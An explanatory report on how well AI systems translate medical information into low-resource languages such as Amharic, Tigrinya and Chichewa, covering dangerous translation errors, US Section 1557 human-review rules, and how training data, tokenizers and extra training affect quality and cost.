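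They judged 46.6% of the discharge sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences inadequate. These rates are not estimates for ordinary text, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for having changed when translated and then translated back. The difference between the two kinds of text is more informative. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, 7.75% of those from discharge summaries had a life-threatening error, compared with a single sentence from the general health information. The vaccine and cancer leaflets that Anyaegbuna and colleagues used are general health information, the safer of the two kinds.

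The table lists errors from this study and the Seattle one, with an estimate of whether an automatic score would notice each of them.

| English source | Translation | Would an automatic score catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| "strict non-weight bearing" | "strict weight bearing" | Probably not, since only a negation is missing |
| Call if your weight rises by 5 pounds | 5 kilograms | Probably not, and a check on digits would pass it too |
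| "nasogastric tube" | "test tube" | Probably not, since one word in a long sentence changes |
| "antibiotics" (Tigrinya) | "insecticide" | Uncertain, see below |
| Amoxicillin, 500 mg twice daily (Amharic) | Dose kept, drug name missing | Perhaps, and a check for drug names would |
| "wean down this medication" (Amharic) | "cut off breasts" | Probably, if it scores each sentence |
| Take rescue medicines when asthma worsens | Whole instruction missing | Probably, if it scores each sentence |

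The tube error shows that a dangerous mistake can have little effect on an automatic score. A nasogastric tube carries food through the nose to the stomach, and the instruction was to check its position before each feeding. Replacing "nasogastric" with "test" in this 16-word sentence still leaves a BLEU score of 82 out of 100 when the English wordings are compared. Lost negations and wrong units barely lowered LaBSE scores in the Greek test, so the errors about weight would probably go unnoticed too. The unit error more than doubles the weight gain at which the patient is told to call a doctor.

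Google Translate consistently rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, so one patient's translated instructions were to go home and take insecticide by mouth. A round-trip test would miss this error if the system made the same mistake in both directions. Google's Amharic versions of the general health documents had a BLEU score of 47.8, higher than the leaflet study's Tagalog, but that score does not show that the translations are safe.

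Nigatu and colleagues tried to prevent errors without changing the translation system. They either had a language model rewrite the English in simpler words first or translated through Arabic, which is related to Amharic and Tigrinya and in which Google did much better in a pilot test. Rewriting cut high-risk errors in Amharic discharge sentences by 3.6 percentage points, and going through Arabic cut those in Tigrinya by 6.8. But rewriting also added errors, such as "stump" becoming "remaining part of your hand" when the source did not specify which limb. Neither method fixed the Tigrinya translation of "antibiotics", because the system lacked the right word.

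### What Section 1557 requires

US law requires hospitals to have a person check translations of this kind. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health programmes. According to the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group (NHeLP, 2024), it applies to organisations that receive federal funds, health programmes that the government runs, and the insurance marketplaces that the act created. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised the current regulations in April 2024.

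Their text on machine translation is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the online code of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of three conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

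A discharge sheet with drug doses would normally meet all three of the rule's conditions for human review. An appointment reminder might meet none, and Brewster and colleagues suggest that hospitals could fully automate such messages in languages where the tool has passed strict tests. The rule does not distinguish between languages or systems, so it treats Claude's Spanish translations the same as Google's Tigrinya translations. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that HHS defines machine translation as automated, text-based and instant, which describes chatbots as well as dedicated translation systems.

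HHS based the requirement on the evidence available when it proposed the rule in 2022. It had reviewed the literature and concluded that every study found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The newer studies undermine that reasoning for Spanish but support it for Somali and, at least with the system that Seattle tested, for Chinese and Vietnamese.

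The requirement still appears to be in force in late 2026. It was in the code on 20 July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity, as HHS (2026) explained in a notice on 1 June.

A second change affects enforcement. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced the end of *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Under the old regulations, an organisation could break the law with a policy that had a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose. LeadingAge reports that HHS issued the new rule without the usual public comment period and that it took effect immediately.

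Discrimination by national origin includes discrimination against people with limited English. Disparate impact covered neutral policies with unequal effects, such as a hospital using one AI tool for everybody when its results were good in Spanish but dangerous in Somali. When the Justice Department made a similar change in December 2025, NHeLP objected that people with limited English would lose a way to challenge such policies. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (October 2026) discusses the possible effects on racial and ethnic disparities in health. The July rule amends the Title VI regulations, but the duty to review machine translations is in the separate Section 1557 regulations, so it seems to survive, with less legal pressure to comply.

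### Does the rule keep translations from patients?

A review requirement protects patients only if someone is available to do it. Martos and colleagues write that a hospital can get a written translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, but that it more often takes several days. By then most patients have gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

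The argument against the rule is that it can leave these patients without a translation. If no Somali translator is free, the hospital may not hand over an unreviewed machine translation, so the family gets the instructions in English. Briva-Iglesias cites an analysis of many studies in which adults who did not share a language with their clinicians were more likely to return to hospital, though less so if they had a professional interpreter. The regulations allow an untrained adult to interpret in a life-threatening emergency until a qualified interpreter arrives, but the paragraph on machine translation contains no such exception.

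The rule may also lead clinicians to use machine translation without the hospital's knowledge. Carreras Tartak and colleagues report that clinicians often use Google Translate informally, which leaves the hospital with no record to check. A looser rule could move that use into a system the hospital has tested and can monitor.

One concern is that errors are hardest to catch in the languages with the fewest translators. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that AI systems, unlike human interpreters, neither ask for clarification nor signal doubt, and produce wrong output as confidently as right output. The paper, which is mainly about interpreting, gives the example of a patient whose idiom for chest pressure is translated as "discomfort". Nothing in the translation looks wrong, so the doctor postpones further tests.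 Lopez Vera argues that if hospitals accept AI as a routine substitute in languages it handles badly, they will make a lower standard of care normal for the people who speak them.

Lopez Vera explicitly sets aside whether AI is better than no interpretation at all, and accepts it as a supplement where no professional is available, under enforceable standards. The case for loosening the rule depends on that question, and the answer varies by language. At the error rates in Seattle, an unreviewed Spanish sheet is clearly better than an English one for a family that reads only Spanish. A Somali sheet may be worse than an English one, because a parent who can't read the English knows to ask for help, but a parent given a readable but wrong Somali text has no reason to. Current models may have changed this, but none of the human-rated tests described here measures whether they have.

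The Stanford group behind the leaflet study has proposed a compromise. As Slator describes it, hospitals could rely on continuous monitoring for well-tested combinations, such as GPT-4o into Spanish, while underrepresented languages and high-risk uses would need independent, publicly registered trials. Waiting for a trial would delay machine translation into Haitian Creole and Somali the most. But a validation study needs bilingual raters only once for each language and model (Brewster and colleagues used six to eight per language), and small hospitals could use the result, whereas the present rule requires a translator for every document.

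Machine drafts can also help scarce translators handle more work without any change to the rule. The median instruction sheet in Seattle had 243 words. At the average speeds Brewster and colleagues measured, a translator would need about 23 minutes to correct a machine draft of that length and 55 minutes to translate it from scratch. Both are far below the usual wait of several days, so most of the delay must come from queues and administration, which those timings don't include. A hospital could shorten the wait by keeping a translator on call, at least in languages where it can find one.

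## Why some languages do better or worse than their corpus share predicts

A language's share of Common Crawl predicts much of its M-GATE score (correlation 0.86), but some languages are far from the trend. A straight line from German to Fijian, with share on a logarithmic scale, predicts a score of about 0.47 for Maltese, which averages about 0.74 over all models. The same line predicts about 0.41 for Quechua and Guarani, which average 0.30 and 0.31. Experiments that add text to a model's training help to show what matters besides the number of web pages.

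### From scarce text to bad translations

A language model learns from examples how likely each token is to come next in a translation. If a medical word makes up one in every million words of a language and a web page has 500 words, the March 2026 crawl would contain the word about 59,000 times in German, 100 times in Tagalog and once in Fijian. A model trained on one example of a word has little information about its other forms or the words that usually surround it. It may use a more common word, keep the English one or leave the word out. A tenfold cut in data still leaves enough examples of everyday words but too few of rarer ones, which may be why quality drops by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold cut.

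The tokenizer adds a second difficulty. Developers usually build its vocabulary before training, by merging characters that often occur together in a sample of text. Common words in languages well represented in the sample become single tokens, while words in a language that is rare in the sample break into fragments, sometimes single characters or parts of characters. To write one such word, the model has to predict several tokens correctly in a row, having had fewer training examples of each.

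Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tried to measure this. Their *token activation rate* is the proportion of a model's vocabulary that turns up when its tokenizer processes a sample of a language:

activation rate = different tokens found in the sample ÷ tokens in the vocabulary

A set of 3,000 Arabic sentences contained 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3-4B, a small model from China, or 1.63%. The idea behind this rate is that a language with more training text gets more tokens of its own.

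In a test of 15 models on 66,000 sentences across 22 language pairs, Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low activation rates in nearly every model, and COMET scores were lower on pairs that included them. The correlation across pairs between COMET and the summed activation rates of the two languages was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except one, where it was 0.32.

Qian and Scherrer present the rate as a measure of how well a model uses a language's tokens when generating text. But they calculate it from the test sentences, not the model's output, so it describes the tokenizer. It also favours languages that share an alphabet, because a French sentence activates many tokens that the tokenizer learned from English, while Khmer letters occur almost only in Khmer.

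They did observe that models that reason before answering wrote longer reasoning when the target language had a low rate (r = −0.26 for four models). They interpret this as the model compensating for weaker ability in the language. With Qwen3-4B, language pairs that got longer reasoning tended to gain more COMET points from it (r = 0.79), but with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp they tended to gain fewer (r = −0.98).

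BLOOMZ and EuroLLM have developers who publish the mix of languages in the training data, so both models were used to check whether activation rate reflects that mix. Across ten languages in each model, the rank correlation between activation rate and share of the training data was 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM. The rate therefore puts languages in roughly the right order, but it is a much weaker guide to the size of the differences. In BLOOMZ, Arabic has 66 times as much training data as Gujarati, but their rates are 2.58% and 2.30%. Tamil has seven times as much data as Gujarati but a lower rate. The EuroLLM training shares add up to 113.5%, so at least one of them is on a different basis from the rest, although this would not change the ranking as long as English stays on top.

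M-GATE provides a harder test of whether token vocabulary holds a language back. Burkert and colleagues found that OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 line tokenize text almost identically, so they should have nearly the same activation rate for any language. Yet GPT-4o scored 0.05 in Tigrinya and GPT-5.5 scored 0.77. Having few tokens for a language may make it harder to learn, but it did not stop GPT-5.5 from learning Tigrinya.

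### Maltese compared with Quechua and Guarani

Burkert and colleagues think Maltese does well because it is an official language of the European Union, with curated parallel data and steady investment, though they inferred this from the scores and did not test it. The explanation is plausible because the EU publishes its laws in all its official languages, so a Maltese regulation has English, French and German counterparts that match it article by article. Such documents may help translation far more than ordinary web pages do, since Shao and colleagues recovered most of their small models' lost translation ability by restoring parallel documents that made up 0.3% of the corpus.

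The closest thing to a test comes from Inuktitut, which has even less web text than Maltese. Zamir and colleagues trained two small translation systems, one for each direction, largely on the *Nunavut Hansard*, the bilingual record of debates in the legislature of Nunavut in northern Canada, plus some children's books, news articles and back-translated text. Averaged over four test sets, the Inuktitut-to-English system scored 32.8 BLEU, while GPT-5, with five example translations in its prompt, scored 14.8.

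Official parallel text can therefore make a language translatable even when little of it is on the web, though mainly for text of the same kind. The system scored 40.2 on the legislature's debates and 26.7 on the children's books. M-GATE's idioms and hedged accusations differ greatly from EU regulations, so legal text alone probably does not explain the Maltese score.

The ABAQUS index cannot settle how much parallel data contributes to translation quality. Massoud and Ahmadi measure parallel data using nine collections, including software menus, TED talks, Wikimedia text and Bible translations, but no collection of EU law. When they fitted the index to translation scores, parallel data received 1.8 of the 10 points of weight and text corpora received 3.0. A different choice of collections might have raised the weight for parallel data, especially for languages like Maltese.

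Related languages and a familiar alphabet may also help. Maltese is a Semitic language, like Arabic, but it uses the Latin alphabet and takes much of its vocabulary from Italian. Tigrinya is also Semitic, but it uses a different script and has a third of Maltese's corpus share. GPT-4o scored 0.79 in Maltese and 0.05 in Tigrinya. The gap was smaller for Claude Fable 5, which scored 0.92 in Maltese and 0.86 in Tigrinya.

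Using the Latin alphabet is clearly not enough for good translation, because Quechua, Guarani, Fijian and Kinyarwanda use it too. Belonging to a large language family is not enough either. Fijian has the lowest average of all, even though it is in the same family as Indonesian, which has about 11,000 times Fijian's share of Common Crawl.

Qian and Scherrer also looked at similarity between languages, using the URIEL database, which records how far apart two languages are in ancestry, grammar, sounds and location. Distance in ancestry correlated only weakly with COMET, between −0.02 and −0.29 for the 15 models, and with 22 pairs anything weaker than about 0.42 could easily be chance. Grammatical distance had a stronger correlation, reaching −0.59 for one model, with lower quality when the grammars differed more. However, most of the 13 languages they tested are well documented, so the result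 may not carry over to a language like Maltese. Stronger evidence that similarity helps comes from Alastruey and colleagues, whose model translated some languages well with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents, probably because they closely resemble a high-resource language.

Quechua and Guarani lack most of these advantages. Neither has a high-resource language in its family or a body of translated law on the EU's scale. Guarani has about six million speakers, twelve times as many as Maltese, so speaker numbers do not explain the difference.

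Another problem for Quechua is that it is a group of varieties. M-GATE tests the Cusco-Collao variety, which has under a million speakers by Ethnologue's estimate, while Peru's 2017 census counted 3.8 million native speakers of all varieties. Burkert and colleagues warn that the varieties are not interchangeable. A model trained on a mixture of them could produce sentences that no single community writes.

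The test may also favour Maltese, which has separate words for "he" (*hu*) and "she" (*hi*). Quechua uses *pay* for both and Guarani uses *ha'e*, so even a good translation can lose some of the information that M-GATE checks. This might lower a strong model's score by several hundredths, but it cannot account for GPT-4o's 0.07 in Quechua, because Finnish also uses one pronoun and the same model scored 0.67 there.

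### Why writing is harder than reading

A model can translate from a poorly documented language into English with only a partial grasp of the source. If it recognises the words for "two", "tablet" and "night", it can produce "Take two tablets at night", because it has learned English well and has learned what medicine leaflets usually contain. To translate in the other direction, it must supply every word itself, with the right endings and in the right order. If it gets an early word wrong, it continues from the mistake. Zamir and colleagues also describe *language drift*, in which a model slips into a different language mid-sentence.

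M-GATE cannot measure translation into a language separately from translation out of it, because the same model translates out of English and back. The Inuktitut experiment scores each direction separately. GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt, scored 10.3 BLEU into English and 0.9 into Inuktitut. Some of that difference comes from BLEU, which gives lower scores to languages with long words. A rough correction is to compare each score with that of Zamir and colleagues' own system on the same sentences, since word length lowers that system's scores too.

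| System | Inuktitut into English | English into Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| Zamir and colleagues' system | 32.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 (37%) | 3.6 (22%) |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 (31%) | 0.9 (5%) |

The percentages show each model's score relative to the dedicated system's. By this measure, both general models did worse translating into Inuktitut than from it, and GPT-4o could hardly write the language. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in both directions, but much more when translating into Inuktitut.

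### What the same text costs in tokens

Splitting words into more tokens makes translation more expensive as well as worse. Burkert and colleagues compared how many tokens each tokenizer uses per character in other languages and in English. German takes about 1.1 times as many as English with most tokenizers. Khmer takes 2.2 times as many with Google's tokenizer, 3.0 with OpenAI's and 13.1 with Mistral's.

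The effect on price can be calculated for two small models that do not reason before answering, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small 4. In July 2026, Google charged $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and Mistral charged $0.15 and $0.60. Suppose a clinic translates a 6,000-character English leaflet into Khmer, and the translation is the same length. With Google's tokenizer, English averages 4.4 characters per token, so Khmer averages 4.4 ÷ 2.2 = 2.0 and the translation takes 3,000 tokens. With Mistral's, Khmer averages 4.6 ÷ 13.1 = 0.35 characters per token, and the translation takes about 17,100 tokens.

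| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the German leaflet | 1,500 | 1,430 |
| Price of 1,000 German leaflets | $2.59 | $1.06 |
| Tokens in the Khmer leaflet | 3,000 | 17,100 |
| Price of 1,000 Khmer leaflets | $4.84 | $10.45 |

Mistral's model costs less than half as much as Google's for German but more than twice as much for Khmer. A clinic that compared only the advertised prices per token would pick the more expensive model for its Khmer patients. The sums are small for leaflets, but the same ratio applies to a national health service or a company that translates millions of messages.

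A model generates one token at a time, so the Khmer leaflet also needs almost six times as many steps with Mistral's tokenizer, and patients may have to wait longer for it. The extra tokens take up more of the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can handle at once, so a long hospital record might fit in English but not in Khmer.

The comparison between the two tokenizers on Khmer is sound because both processed the same sentences. Comparing Khmer with German is less exact because Burkert and colleagues measured different sentences in each language, and a character carries more information in some scripts than in others. Google's tokenizer uses 3.2 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English, but Chinese takes far fewer characters to express the same meaning.

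### Adding text on purpose

Languages with more web text also tend to have richer speakers, more schools and more attention from AI companies, so corpus share could correlate with translation quality even if the text itself mattered little. A better test is to train an existing model further on text in a particular language and compare it with the original.

Zamir and colleagues gave Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, extra training for Chichewa and Māori, both low-resource by their word counts. The extra text was about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. A third of each set was web text in the language, a third was English educational text translated into the language with Microsoft's Azure Translator, and a third was English, to keep the model from losing its English. The table gives BLEU scores on FLORES-200 sentences before and after the extra training.

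| Parameters | Chichewa into English | English into Chichewa | Māori into English | English into Māori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.0 → 14.8 | 0.4 → 9.5 | 3.4 → 17.5 | 0.4 → 18.2 |
| 4 billion | 17.3 → 23.9 | 2.2 → 12.8 | 14.4 → 25.9 | 2.6 → 24.4 |
| 12 billion | 25.6 → 27.8 | 9.7 → 13.8 | 23.3 → 30.2 | 10.6 → 25.1 |

Quality rose in every case, so the link between data and quality is at least partly causal. The gains were largest in translation into the low-resource language. The four-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose by 38% from Chichewa into English and almost sixfold from English into Chichewa. Each comparison keeps the target language the same, so BLEU's quirks with Chichewa words do not distort it.

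A larger model can partly make up for scarce data. Before the extra training, the 12-billion-parameter model's BLEU score for translation into Chichewa was four times that of the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. After it, the two scored almost the same, which suggests that the supply of good Chichewa text had become the limit. Zamir and colleagues' finished 4-billion-parameter chat model also scored higher into Chichewa than Google's 27-billion-parameter chat model (13.3 against 8.2).

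Part of the new text came from Azure Translator, so the models were partly learning from that system's output. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if Chichewa speakers put more pages on the web. To separate the effects of the different sources of text, Zamir and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Chichewa model on four mixtures of them. The scores are averages over all their benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning in Chichewa rather than translation.

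| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.95 |
| Unedited Chichewa web text | 48.77 |
| Chichewa web text rewritten by a language model | 49.44 |
| The same, plus English text | 49.60 |
| The same, plus English text translated into Chichewa | 51.82 |

About three quarters of the total gain came from ordinary Chichewa web text. Using such text, the simplest remedy, therefore seems to produce most of the gain for languages that have a usable amount of it.

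It has a price, though. The four-billion chat model trained for Chichewa got worse in many other languages. Zamir and colleagues cite earlier work on this *curse of multilinguality*, in which adding languages to a model of fixed size lowers its average performance. Their remedy is to merge models by arithmetic on their parameters:

merged = base + 0.4 × (chat − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa − base)

Here "base" is the original model, "chat" is Google's version trained to follow instructions, and "Chichewa" is the version with the extra training. The merged model regained nearly all of its ability in the other languages and kept most of the improvement in Chichewa. The weights are a compromise, because more weight on the Chichewa model raised Chichewa scores up to 0.7 but lowered English ones.

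### Poor and machine-translated web text

More pages also help less if they are of poor quality, as many pages in low-resource languages are. At M-GATE's average slope, a language that doubled its share of Common Crawl would gain only about 0.04, even if the new pages were as good as the old. Zamir and colleagues found formatting errors, noise and barely coherent passages even in FineWeb2's filtered text.

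Using a large language model to rewrite the text, correcting it and removing toxic material, raised the Chichewa model's average by only 0.67 points, whereas adding the unedited text had raised it by 8.82. On this evidence, noisy text is much better than none. The comparison is a weak test of how much quality matters, because the text had already passed FineWeb2's filters and the rewriting model may not have written good Chichewa.

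Correcting obvious noise in a corpus also leaves the errors that native speakers make. On M-GATE's hardest grammar items, models flagged only 45% of the sentences that contained a mistake. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many of those mistakes are common in the models' training text. A model trained on thousands of examples of a wrong form will tend to treat it as correct, and more text with the same form will not help.

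Machine-translated pages are harder to judge. In the Chichewa experiment, translated text added 2.22 points, but Zamir and colleagues had first compared five translation systems by translating 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, and chosen the best. Azure Translator scored 44.9 BLEU, Google Translate 42.4, GPT-4o 34.0 and a 3.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's NLLB 18.3. The researchers also selected and cleaned the English text. A website owner who uses whatever translation tool is at hand takes none of these steps, and the page may not show how it was produced.

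Machine-translated text can pass one system's mistakes on to the next. If a health website published Google Translate's mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticide", the error would join the small stock of Tigrinya medical text from which later models learn. If several sites did so, the wrong word could become the most common one. In German, thousands of pages by native speakers would outweigh the mistake. The new Tigrinya pages would raise the language's corpus share while making its medical translations worse.

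Burkert and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing tokenizers. They considered using translated sentences, which would have given every language the same content, but decided that translations into the lowest-resource languages were not yet good enough. They instead used sentences that professional linguists had written and checked.
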